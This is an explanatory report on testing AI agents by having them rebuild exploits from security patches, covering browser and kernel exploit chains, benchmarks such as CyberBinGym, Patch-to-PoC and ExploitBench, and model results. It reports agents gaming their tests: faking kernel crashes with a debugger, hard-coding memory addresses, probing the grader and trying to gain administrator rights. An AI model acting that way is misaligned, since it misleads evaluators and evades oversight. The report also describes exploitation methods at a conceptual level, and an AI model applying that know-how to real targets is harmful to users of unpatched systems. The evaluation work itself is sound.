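# Rebuilding exploits from security patches as a test of AI hacking ability

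## N-days, patches and exploit chains

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the developers meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running the outsider's own code. It is called a zero-day while the developers do not know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. Once they publish a fix, called a patch, the vulnerability becomes an n-day. It remains one as long as some machines have not installed the patch, and it is still just as exploitable on those machines.

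The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. In a browser, the gap can begin before there is an update to install. Chrome's developers work in a public code repository, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it is added. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the fix typically takes weeks more to reach the version that most people run. Google (2022) reported a wait of 35 days for Chrome 76 and an average of 18 days for later versions. Google counts only the days until the update ships, so the patch gap is a week longer for a user who leaves the browser open for another week.

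Elsewhere the gap is often longer. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixes to the Linux kernel often take dozens of days to get from the main project to the systems built on it, such as Ubuntu and Android, and that maintainers have overlooked some for more than half a year. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Almost two months after its disclosure, 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's top million were still vulnerable.

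An attacker who works inside the patch gap already has the fix. Researchers can put an AI agent (a language model that runs commands, reads the results and tries again) in the same position by giving it the fix and the unrepaired program, then checking whether it produces a working attack. The result is direct evidence of how well the agent could exploit the patch gap. Some people also hope it indicates whether the agent could attack software through flaws that nobody has found yet, which is much harder to test.

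### One attack, four barriers

Suppose someone using Chrome on Windows opens a web page that an attacker controls. Chrome runs the page's JavaScript in its script engine, V8. The engine is the first barrier, since it should let the code work on the page and touch nothing else. A flaw in the engine might let a carefully written script damage memory it shouldn't be able to access, and the first sign is usually a crash. An input that triggers the flaw in this way is called a proof of concept, or PoC. It shows that the flaw is real and that the attacker can trigger it, but it doesn't give the attacker any control.

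An exploit lets the attacker do something they shouldn't be able to do. To build one from a PoC, the attacker has to turn that damage into a primitive, a reusable ability that here is typically reading and writing the engine's memory at chosen locations. The V8 team wrote in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the kind of process that draws web pages. In 60% of those cases, the flaw was in V8.

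A few years ago such a primitive would usually have given an attacker access to the whole renderer. Now there is a second barrier, the engine sandbox, around the part of memory where the engine keeps a script's data. Inside the sandbox, the engine stores each location as a distance from the sandbox's start, and it reaches anything outside only through a protected table. A script that corrupts these values therefore still can't reach memory outside the sandbox. To escape, the attacker needs an additional vulnerability in the engine sandbox itself. The attacker can then read and write memory throughout the renderer, and from there run native code in it.

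That code is still confined by the third barrier, the sandbox around the process. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document for this part of Chrome's open-source base, assumes that the code inside is already malicious. On Windows, a renderer can open almost none of the computer's files and cannot start other programs or read the clipboard. It relies on the more privileged browser process for most of what it needs, and that process checks requests against a policy. An attacker can escape by exploiting a mistake in how the browser process handles those requests. In early 2026, Google's AI tools found a mistake of this kind that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and would have let a compromised renderer make the browser read local files. A complete escape gives the attacker roughly the same permissions as the logged-in user.

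The last barrier is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every program may do. An attacker with an ordinary user's rights can use a suitable kernel flaw to take control of the whole computer. The process sandbox relies on the operating system to enforce its rules, and according to the Chromium document, there is no practical way on Windows to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. An attacker with the right kernel flaw may therefore go straight from the renderer to the kernel without needing a flaw in the browser process.

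An exploit chain is a series of exploits or primitives in which each gives access to the next, and a full chain crosses every barrier up to control of the machine. *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a 2024 OffensiveCon talk, shows the typical chain through V8 as three separate bugs, one in the engine, one in the engine sandbox and one in Chrome's process sandbox. The attacker also faces mitigations, which are built-in defences that leave flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. For example, Windows can load a program at random addresses, so an attacker who can write anywhere in memory must first find out where to write. Because each barrier takes its own flaw and its own work, a test that stops at the engine covers only part of what a real attacker would need.

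### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A patch has to change the faulty code, so comparing the software before and after the patch (a patch diff) leads to the flaw, usually quickly, because developers tend to change as little as they can. For open-source software, analysts can simply read the published change. Compiled software takes more skill to compare because build tools rearrange the program's layout each time, so analysts use special comparison programs to separate changes in logic from changes in layout.

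*Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a post by the security firm Errata Security, describes an early case. The discoverers of the Windows flaw that led to the Blaster worm refused to publish any details. The post's writer, who was building attack-detection software at the time and needed those details, compared the patched and unpatched versions, worked out the flaw and made a PoC from it. According to the post, many security companies were doing this regularly by 2008, and so were criminal groups.

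Chrome's security team asks its developers not to disguise security fixes by obscuring code or commit messages, because it expects attackers to work around this. It asks them to ship fixes faster instead (Ressler, 2023, *The Chromium Chronicle #32*). Errata Security expected disguised patches to lead to an arms race in which each disguise would be easy to counter, and pointed out that customers already complained about slow and buggy patches.

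### Generating exploits automatically, 2008

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed that, for one common kind of fix, a program could use the information in a patch to build an exploit without a human analyst. Their method starts with a program P, its patched version P′, and a rule φ, chosen in advance, that classifies a program's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x for which φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe. Such an input triggers unsafe behaviour before the fix but not after it, so it must be using the flaw that the fix removed.

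The method rests on the observation that many fixes just add a missing check on input. One toy example takes a number from the user and adds two or three to it to get the size of a block of memory. If the number is close to the largest that 32 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to zero or close to it, and the block is far too small. The repaired version checks that the sum is larger than the original number. Only three inputs out of about 4.3 billion fail that check, and these are the same ones that break the old version. Someone with the patch can calculate these inputs, which random guessing would hardly ever find.

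The system did this on compiled code. An off-the-shelf tool listed the checks that the new version had added. For each check, the system built a logical formula describing every input that would reach the check and fail it along selected routes through the program. A solver then looked for an input satisfying the formula, and a monitor ran the old program on that input to see whether it misbehaved. Choosing the routes was much of the difficulty. A formula built from one recorded run was small and quick to solve, but the new check might be impossible to fail along that run's route. Covering every route avoided this problem but could exhaust the solver's memory, so for two of the flaws only a mixture of the two methods worked.

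The team tried the method on five Microsoft programs: a Windows interface library that web pages could reach through Internet Explorer, a web-server filter, the network code, the graphics system and an image reader. It succeeded on all five, taking from 28 seconds to a little over six minutes, including the time to compare versions. These times count only the relevant check, on the assumption that an attacker would try all the candidates in parallel. The team knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws.

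Two limits of this result matter for any work that builds on it. The method assumes that the fix adds a check, so it doesn't cover a fix that only makes a memory buffer bigger. The paper also counts any input that breaks the safety rule as an exploit, including many that others would call a PoC. Three of the five results were at first only crashes, but the team then took control in those cases by choosing what to overwrite and relaunching the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out the right way.

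Errata Security called the paper overstated. It said that a working exploit takes five steps: find what changed, find values that make the changed code fail, construct a file or network message that reaches that code from outside, use the failure to run code despite the mitigations, and adapt the result to different versions of the target. It said the paper automated the second step, which rarely takes a person more than a couple of minutes. The criticism is partly right, because the system often began from a recorded run that a person had picked for already coming near the flawed code. That is a good part of the third step, which Errata Security thought the hardest. But the criticism goes too far for at least two of the five programs. The web-server exploit read files that should have been protected, and the network exploit froze the whole machine, which in each case was the full attack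 that the flaw allowed.

Wijayadi and colleagues, including Dawn Song, who also co-wrote the 2008 paper, gave AI agents much the same problem. An agent can read code and experiment, so it does not need the fix to take one particular form, and it can attempt the steps that the older system left to people.

### How long it took people

The speed at which skilled humans build exploits from patches is a useful comparison for AI, but the evidence is messier than the usual figures suggest. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives three of these figures. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

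The Mandiant figure appears to be reversed. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws, of which attackers first exploited 42%, or about 25, after the patch. Attackers exploited 12% within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. The text treats these percentages as shares of all 60 flaws, which means about 16 were exploited within a month and about nine later. (As shares of the 25, they would give about seven and 18, which does not match 16 either.) On Mandiant's numbers, attackers exploited most of these n-days in under a month, including two within hours.

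WannaCry is also a poor measure of how long it takes to rebuild an attack from a patch, because its exploit wasn't made that way. The exploit came from the US National Security Agency, which had it while the flaw was still a zero-day, and it leaked in early 2017. The 59 days measure how long it took somebody to put a stolen tool to use.

Other counts suggest a median of about a month between patch and exploit. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that of 11,079 published exploits, 14% came out before the patch, 23% within a week after it and 50% within a month after it. CPO Magazine reports that in Mandiant's later data on 2023, 12% of n-days were exploited within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

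These figures don't directly measure how long it takes to build an exploit. The date of the first known attack depends on when someone chose to attack and when someone else noticed, so the exploit may have existed for weeks before that. The figures also leave out flaws that nobody exploited, which makes exploitation look faster than it is. Errata Security may be a better guide to what skilled people can do when they try. It wrote in 2008 that for a major flaw, somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch, and that its own staff managed this a couple of times a month. AI agents that build some exploits from recent Firefox and Windows fixes within hours are therefore fast compared with typical attackers, but less far ahead of the best ones. Few people had the skills to work that quickly, and Xiao and colleagues also say that reverse-engineering expertise had long been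 the bottleneck.

### From patched flaws to unknown ones

A proxy test measures one ability as evidence about another that is harder to measure. The proposal to use n-days as a proxy for zero-days comes down to an argument with three premises:

1. The agent can rebuild working exploits for n-days in well-defended software, starting from the fix.
2. Rebuilding them takes the same skills as attacking flaws that nobody knows about.
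3. Memory does not inflate the score: the model did not pick up these exploits, or parts of them, in training, and cannot look them up during the test.

**Conclusion:** a high score is evidence of top-tier hacking ability, the kind that elite human teams show when they attack zero-days.

The first premise rests on measurement, and its weight depends on how much of the exploit chain the test covers and how strict the grader is, meaning whatever decides that an attempt succeeded. The third premise depends on dates and on what people have published about each flaw.

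The second premise cannot be true of the whole job, because someone attacking an unknown flaw has to find it first, and a patch removes most of that work. In the toy example above, it cuts 4.3 billion candidates down to three. The two tasks plausibly share the later work of reaching the flawed code, building primitives and getting past mitigations. The argument therefore needs the narrower claim that this shared work is the hard part, and that an agent able to do it would not need long to find a flaw. Errata Security's ranking of the steps gives that claim some support, but it covers only steps that come after the patch, not the difficulty of finding flaws without one.

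Even if the proxy argument fails, rebuilding exploits from patches is a dangerous ability in itself. The WannaCry attack came about two months after Microsoft had released a fix. It still affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the 2017 *Investigation* by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, and the British health service declared a major incident. Xiao and colleagues write that n-days cause a large fraction of real-world harm and are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch is a guide to the bug.

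Attackers exploited most of the 60 flaws in Mandiant's data before a patch existed, but that count covers only the first use of each flaw. Other attackers can start using a flaw after it is disclosed. Metrick and colleagues describe one in Adobe's Flash Player that a North Korean group was using as a zero-day by September 2017. A Russian group was using it within eight days of its disclosure, and financially motivated criminals were within about a month. An agent that can turn patches into exploits would increase this later exploitation.

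This fallback works if the skills don't carry over to unknown flaws, since the score still measures the n-day threat. But if memory inflated the score, it also overstates the n-day threat, at least for fresh patches, because there is nothing to remember about them yet.

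## What the agent is given to work from

Researchers who ask an agent to exploit a known flaw may give it anything from a short description to an input that already crashes the program. These are very different tasks, so a success rate means little without knowing what the agent started with. Five starting points are common, listed here from the least information to the most:

1. The agent has only an advisory or a similar public description, which usually names the affected component and the type of flaw. It has to find the faulty code, work out which input reaches it, trigger the flaw and build the exploit.
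2. The agent has a compiled patch, meaning the program before and after the fix in the form that computers run. It has to reconstruct what the code does and pick the fix out from any other changes before it can do the rest.
3. The agent has a source patch, so it can read the changed lines as the developers wrote them. It still has to work out why the old lines were unsafe and how to reach them from outside.
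4. The agent has a source patch along with the commit message (the developers' note explaining the change) or a regression test (a check they add so that the flaw doesn't come back). A good message explains the cause, and a regression test may trigger the flaw on the old version as it stands.
5. The agent has a ready-made PoC. It can trigger the flaw from the start and only has to turn that into control.

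Not every test fits neatly on this scale. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) supplies a PoC, a description and the source code, but withholds the patch by default. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) supplies the patch with its tests but no separate PoC. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because some of ExploitGym's browser PoCs came from the tests that developers had published with their fixes.

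In one study, Xiao and colleagues gave the agent different material for Firefox and Windows. For Firefox, they supplied the source patch but removed the regression test and withheld the advisory. For Windows, whose source code isn't public, they supplied the compiled files, the advisory, and the function names. They also supplied a function-by-function list of the differences between the two versions, so the agent didn't have to compare them itself.

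*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the starting information matters by varying it for the same flaws. The team collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects and asked agents for PoCs. With only the unpatched source code, an agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws. With a description as well, it reproduced about 9%. The rate rose further when the team added a record of where the program had crashed, and again when it added the source patch. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so these rates are out of date, but the agent clearly did better with more information. The 3.5% also understates how often the agent found a flaw, because it got no credit for triggering one other than the target.

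### Starting from a description

One widely reported early test gave the agent very little information. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 flaws in open-source software, most of them in websites and web tools. They gave an agent the public description of each flaw, nearly always from the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known flaws. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. Nine other models and two common scanning tools exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%).

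Fang and colleagues report that, without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. This doesn't quite fit their conclusion that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. If finding the flaw had been the main difficulty, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the five. Five cases are too few to settle anything, but they suggest that the description helped the agent with more than finding the flaw.

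The security researcher Chris Rohlf's explanation was that the agent could search the web. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all of them very simple, so the description may have been useful mainly as a search query. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing), and that the agent exploited nine of these. This is evidence that the agent wasn't relying on memory, but it doesn't rule out that it found exploits online. Fang and colleagues also kept their prompts out of the published paper, and Rohlf complained that they had not released the agent's code or outputs either, so outsiders could not check how often it had simply found an exploit and run it. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day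 Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) rejects the paper's conclusions altogether. That seems too strong, since finding a published exploit and getting it to work is still a useful skill for an attacker. But the difference between 87% and 7% doesn't measure the value of a description alone.

### Starting from a compiled patch

Wijayadi and colleagues built CyberBinGym to test an attacker who has only the compiled update. It consists of 100 tasks based on past flaws in 53 open-source projects, which handle images, documents, network traffic, encryption and the like. The projects' source code is public, but the team withheld it, along with any description of the flaw. The team also stripped the compiled files of function and variable names that would help a reader follow the code. The agent can run both the old and updated versions, take them apart with standard reverse-engineering tools, and send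 input to a separate service running the old version. The agent can download software packages but cannot search the web.

The agent has to find the security fix among unrelated changes. The typical program has about 2,800 functions. The two versions in a typical CyberBinGym task differ by about 1,000 lines of source code across 30 files, because the comparison includes other changes made around the same time. The typical patch in the older CyberGym collection changes seven lines in one file. CyberBinGym is closer to what an attacker faces with a real software update, which often mixes security fixes with other changes.

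The team scores the PoC and the exploit separately. To test a PoC, the grader runs it on builds of both versions that stop when they detect a memory error. The PoC passes if the old version stops and the patched one doesn't. To test an exploit, the grader checks whether the agent has obtained a secret from a file that the attacked program has no permission to read. People then review the record of the run to make sure the agent didn't get the secret through a shortcut in the test environment. The exploit doesn't have to use the flaw that the patch fixed, so an agent that finds a different way into the old version also passes.

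The main results, with the models' safeguards off, were as follows:

| Model | Flaws recovered (valid PoC) | Programs exploited | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 | 5.8 hours |

For the two stronger models, getting from a compiled patch to a crash is now mostly routine, but turning the crash into an exploit isn't. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because nobody has shown that all 100 programs can be exploited. But 22 of them were exploited by at least one agent, and on those 22, Claude Opus 5 stopped at a crash 13 times and Kimi K3 17 times. In one of these tasks, all three agents produced the same kind of crash. Claude decided that the flaw only allowed it to read memory, and Kimi found no way to overwrite anything useful. GPT-5.6 kept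 changing the input until it could overwrite a small area of memory, then worked out which later operation would use the damaged data, and got the secret.

#### How much the patch helped

To measure the value of the patch, Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 on 20 of the tasks without the patched program. It produced valid PoCs for 11, compared with 18 when it had both versions. The patched program helps the agent find the flaw and lets it check that an input crashes only the old version. Average cost also fell, from about $37 to $31 per task.

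With the patch, the number of tasks exploited rose from two of 20 (10%) to five (25%), a difference that could be due to luck. Even in the best case, where the agent gained three tasks and lost none, all three would favour the patch one time in eight by luck alone. Results also vary a lot between runs. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 attempted each of 20 tasks three times and exploited five of them at least once, but it succeeded in only seven of the 15 runs on those five. The effect on PoCs is harder to attribute to luck. It is also smaller than the effect of switching off extended reasoning, which left GPT-5.6 with six PoCs and no exploits on the same 20 tasks, even with the patch.

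An audit of the 26 successful runs, 20 by GPT-5.6 and six by Claude Opus 5, gives some further evidence that the patch mattered. In 17 runs, differences between the two versions led the agent directly to the flaw it then exploited. In one of these, the agent noticed that the new version of a function checked a length that the old version did not. In seven more runs, the patch influenced the search but didn't identify the flaw the agent used. In the other two, it is unclear from the record whether the patch helped.

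GPT-5.6 assigned these labels, so it was classifying its own work in most of the runs, although it had to cite the steps that supported each label. Only successful runs were labeled. The audit shows how the agent used the patch in those runs, but it can't show that the agent would have failed without it.

In four of the seven indirect cases, GPT-5.6 judged that the patched flaw was too weak to give it control and looked for a different one in the old version. Its exploit score therefore partly reflects its ability to find flaws that the patch did not reveal. This may also be why GPT-5.6 exploited 27.5% of the tasks that the team had rated as most complex, compared with 15% of the simplest. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that larger programs give an attacker more to choose from, though they note that the groups are too small to establish this.

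#### Adding a description, and adding defences

If the agent already has the patch, a description of the flaw seems to add little. Wijayadi and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks. With the descriptions, Kimi K3 went from 32 valid PoCs to 35 and from no exploits to one, while GPT-5.6 went from 45 valid PoCs to 43 and from 12 exploits to 10. Single runs vary too much for any of these changes to mean much.

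A description can still make a big difference to a single task. On a flaw in a compression library, Kimi K3 used the description to go straight to the right part of the code, and had a working exploit after 2.6 hours and $9 of model use. Without it, the model spent 10.7 hours and $56 on wrong ideas and did not even produce a valid PoC. Descriptions and patches may both help mainly with finding the flaw, in which case an agent that can find it from the patch would have little use for the description. That would also fit the CyberGym result, where the description greatly helped an agent that had no patch.

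The main CyberBinGym test used programs without the full set of standard protections against exploits. The team then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding protections such as randomised addresses and hidden values that reveal when something has overwritten the stack, a part of memory attackers often target. GPT-5.6 still recovered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two of the programs. Both exploits corrupted writable data outside the protected areas. One also relied on memory addresses from the program's diagnostic messages, which a real target might not reveal.

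The mitigations clearly stopped some attacks. In one case, the protected program detected the overwritten stack and shut down before the agent could use it. But the mitigations don't account for the whole fall from 20 to two. The team had picked these 20 programs because GPT-5.6 had succeeded on them once, and in the repeated runs described above, it succeeded less than half the time even on programs it could exploit. It would probably have failed on many of the 20 the second time without any extra protection. Wijayadi and colleagues also attribute part of the drop to differences in the agent's search and faults in the test service.

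### Starting from a source patch

Pu and colleagues gave their agent source patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. The flaws came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits, so all are known to be exploitable. For each flaw, the agent received the patch with its commit message and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the patch. It could read the kernel's source code, write and run programs, and inspect the running kernel with a debugger. It had no internet access.

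The study measures crashes, not exploits. The kernel included a detector that turns memory errors into immediate crashes, and a script counted any kernel crash as a success. This rule is looser than CyberBinGym's, which also requires that the patched version not crash, so the team checked every success from the stronger model's first run by hand and confirmed that each crash came from the right flaw. They also found four cases in which an agent had tried to fake a crash, for example by using the debugger to change the kernel's memory, and counted these as failures.

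The stronger model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in one run, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. It triggered 52 in a second run, and 63 in at least one of the two. A third attempt at the remaining flaws brought the total to 64, and further attempts added none. GPT-5.1 Codex, on a lower reasoning setting, triggered 47. Both models did nearly as well on flaws fixed after their knowledge cutoff as on earlier ones.

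Pu and colleagues' agent is a big improvement on what was possible without language models. The best earlier tool, SyzDirect, tries huge numbers of inputs and favours those that come closest to the patched code. Its developers reported that it triggered 42 of 100 kernel flaws, given ten runs at each, and that successes took almost 12 hours on average. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of the same 100 flaws, and their agent triggered 57 of those, in 17 minutes on average. Even if the 15 flaws they couldn't rebuild are counted as failures, the agent triggered more than SyzDirect did.

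Race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, were far harder to trigger. The stronger model triggered seven of 24 (29%), compared with 49 of the 76 other flaws (64%). A patch may show which operations are involved, but the agent still has to make them overlap, sometimes within a very short window. Flaws in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already released were also hard. Excluding races, the model triggered 36 of the 60 flaws in which the kernel uses released memory or releases the same memory twice, compared with 13 of the 15 in which it reads or writes outside a block of memory.

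#### What the commit message adds

The stronger model succeeded more often when the commit message gave more detail. Pu and colleagues sorted the messages into three groups. The model succeeded on 46% of the 13 flaws whose messages didn't mention a problem that anyone could trigger, 56% of the 79 whose messages mentioned one without saying how to trigger it, and 75% of the eight whose messages gave the steps. The first and last groups are small, and flaws with detailed messages might be easier for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the messages helped.

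The team also reran the test on the same 100 flaws with the messages removed, which is much better evidence. The stronger model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, and the other model's fell from 47% to 36%. The stronger model failed to trigger 23 flaws that it had triggered before, and triggered six new ones. When the team repeated the original test with the messages included, the same model failed on 11 it had triggered before and triggered seven new ones, so the drop is larger than normal variation would explain. Almost all the losses came from flaws whose messages had contained something useful. Where the message hadn't acknowledged a problem, removing it made no difference to the stronger model's total.

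Taking away the agent's tools mattered less. Without the debugger, the stronger model's success rate fell by one percentage point. It fell by ten points without the command-line programs for controlling parts of the kernel, and by six with simpler instructions, but neither of these drops was statistically significant. Without the command-line programs, the agent read more of the source code and wrote its own replacements.

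These results also bear on whether developers should disguise their security fixes, which Chrome's security team advises against. Removing the message would have prevented 17 of 56 crashes, or about 30%, but an attacker with this agent could still have triggered 39 of the 100 flaws from the code alone. It could also hinder other developers, who need those messages to understand the change. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers disguised the code as well.

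Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that their agent did not trigger in any version of the test. In three cases the problem was the test environment, and in two the agent could not get the timing right. In the other eight, it had misunderstood the flaw. In one of these, the patch and the message mentioned one type of kernel object, but the damage was to a related type that neither mentioned. The agent worked only on the wrong type. A person might make the same mistake, but would perhaps drop the idea sooner when nothing crashed.

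People have exploited all 100 of these flaws, but the study doesn't show how many exploits the agent could have built. CyberBinGym's results suggest that it would be far fewer than 56, but its agents had no source code, which may matter more for building an exploit than for causing a crash.

### Starting from a crash

Some evidence on this last point comes from the 41 flaws that appear in both CyberBinGym and ExploitGym. For these flaws, an ExploitGym agent starts with the source code, a description, a working PoC and a record of the crash. Wijayadi and colleagues found that ExploitGym's published results include a captured secret for 18 of the 41. Their own three agents, which started from compiled patches, together captured secrets for nine, all among those 18.

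GPT-5.6 missed ten of the 18, but for nine of those ten it had produced a valid PoC. It therefore already had a crash, the main thing ExploitGym supplies, which suggests that the PoC didn't make the difference. The source code may matter more, because it shows how the program arranges its data and what an attacker could usefully overwrite. In at least two cases, though, the successful ExploitGym run used a different flaw from the one GPT-5.6 had been working on. The two tests also differ in their environments and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the source code.

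## Grading the steps from crash to code execution

CyberBinGym scores crashes and exploits separately, and GPT-5.6 did far better on crashes. Neither score shows how far the agent got in between.

A crash is weak evidence of exploitation because programs crash for many reasons. A program may run out of memory or shut itself down after an internal check fails, and neither gives an attacker control. Lee and Brumley point out that even a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until something breaks, can trigger a flaw.

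Some serious flaws hardly ever cause a crash. V8 speeds up scripts by compiling them into native code while they run, and a mistake in that compiler produces wrong code, which crash detectors usually miss. Wang and colleagues describe an ExploitGym task in which the supplied PoC crashed only a developers' build of V8, where an extra internal check stopped the program. The ordinary build reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution, but only with the engine sandbox and other defences switched off.

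An exploit grader has to verify that the agent used the right flaw, gained real control, and didn't fake the result.

### Differential tests and random secrets

A grader can check the flaw with a differential test, as CyberBinGym does for PoCs. The input must make the old build fail but not the fixed one. This rejects inputs that would crash any version, for example by using up memory. The test can still accept the wrong flaw if the input depends on some other change between the two versions. ExploitBench keeps this risk small by building the versions from just before and just after the fix.

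A grader can check whether an exploit controls what it reads by putting a random number in memory that the attacker shouldn't be able to reach, giving the exploit the location, and requiring the number in return. With a 64-bit number, the chance of guessing correctly is about one in 18 billion billion. To check control over writing, the grader picks a value and a location, then checks whether the value has been written there.

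An agent could still cheat, or fool itself, by copying a memory address it saw during testing into the exploit. ExploitBench therefore runs each submission three times, changing the secrets and the memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. A later scan found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses, none of which earned credit. The rule also denies credit to real exploits that work only some of the time, which Lee and Brumley accept because they want to measure reliable exploits.

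Agents sometimes fake results, as Pu and colleagues found when theirs used a debugger to corrupt the kernel. ExploitBench runs submissions on its own clean copies of V8, so an agent's changes to its working copy don't affect the score. The grader stops a submitted script from reading files, where it might find the secrets, and from exiting with a made-up crash code. It also collects results through a separate channel, so printing the expected answer doesn't help. The scan found 19 attempts to inspect the grader or gain administrator rights and two attempts to write to protected locations. All of them failed.

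### A ladder of 16 capabilities

ExploitBench applies these checks to 41 flaws in V8. Lee and Brumley date all of them to 2024 or later, although at least one has a 2023 number in the CVE list. The grader awards up to 16 flags, one for each capability the agent demonstrates, in five tiers:

| Tier | Flags | What the agent must do | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Run the patched function and the patched lines | A special build records which lines ran |
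| Triggering | 3 | Make the old version misbehave | The grader compares how the old and fixed builds end, and looks for memory-error reports |
| Control inside the engine sandbox | 4 | Locate an object, forge one, and read and write the sandbox's memory | Fresh objects and random numbers |
| Control outside the engine sandbox | 5 | Find three randomly placed regions of memory, and read and write anywhere in the process | Random secrets outside the sandbox |
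| Code execution | 2 | Redirect the program to a chosen address, and run native code | The program must jump to a random address, and its main thread must take on a random name that JavaScript cannot set |

The agent can submit any number of scripts and keeps every flag it earns for the rest of the run, so it can work on one primitive at a time before combining them. The grader reports only which flags each script earned. The agent does not have to reach the tiers in order. In one successful run, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, had read and written memory inside the sandbox before it earned a flag for a crash.

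The target is V8 running by itself with its normal defences on, so an exploit in the top tier gets through the engine and its sandbox but not the other two barriers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares this to taking over a single browser tab.

#### One run, scored two ways

Suppose an agent is working on a hypothetical flaw. Its inputs reach the patched function and the patched lines, which earns two flags. One input crashes the old build, triggers the memory-error detector and leaves the fixed build unharmed, which earns three more. The agent then works out how to locate an object, forge one, and read memory inside the sandbox, which earns another three. It can also write memory there, but only when certain objects happen to be adjacent, and the write works in two of the grader's three rounds. It earns no flag for the write, and it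 never escapes the sandbox.

This run passes a test that requires only a valid crash, but it gets the same mark as a run that crashed the engine and went no further. If the test requires code execution, this run fails along with those that never reached the patched code. It scores eight out of 16 on the ladder, and its flags show that the agent had almost complete control inside the sandbox.

The ladder score also leaves out some useful information. The unreliable write adds nothing to the score, even though it might need only a small repair. Every flag has the same weight, although three of these eight describe a single crash. Another run could score eight with two flags for coverage, one for triggering, all four for control inside the sandbox and one for locating memory outside it. That run would be more worrying, because the agent would have begun to get past the sandbox. An agent that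 scores eight may also have earned its flags with separate submissions, without ever having one script that did all eight things.

### Results in May 2026

Lee and Brumley tested nine models. In the main condition, every model used the same simple program, with three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. They limited turns because a spending limit would penalise expensive models, and a time limit would penalise models whose provider was slow that day.

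For each model and tier, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model earned at least one flag in any of its three runs. The code-execution column includes only runs in which the model ran its own native code.

| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
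| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Every model reached the patched code for nearly every flaw, but this mostly shows that the models could read the patch. GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and Haiku triggered some of the flaws but rarely got further. GPT-5.5, Gemini, Opus and Sonnet built primitives inside the sandbox for 10 to 16 flaws but hardly ever escaped it.

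Mythos Preview did much better, but the sandbox was its main obstacle too. It gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and outside it on 21, and on 18 of those 21 it ran its own code. Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary on the ladder, but that is true only of the 21 flaws on which it escaped the sandbox. On the typical flaw among the 18, only two of its three runs reached code execution.

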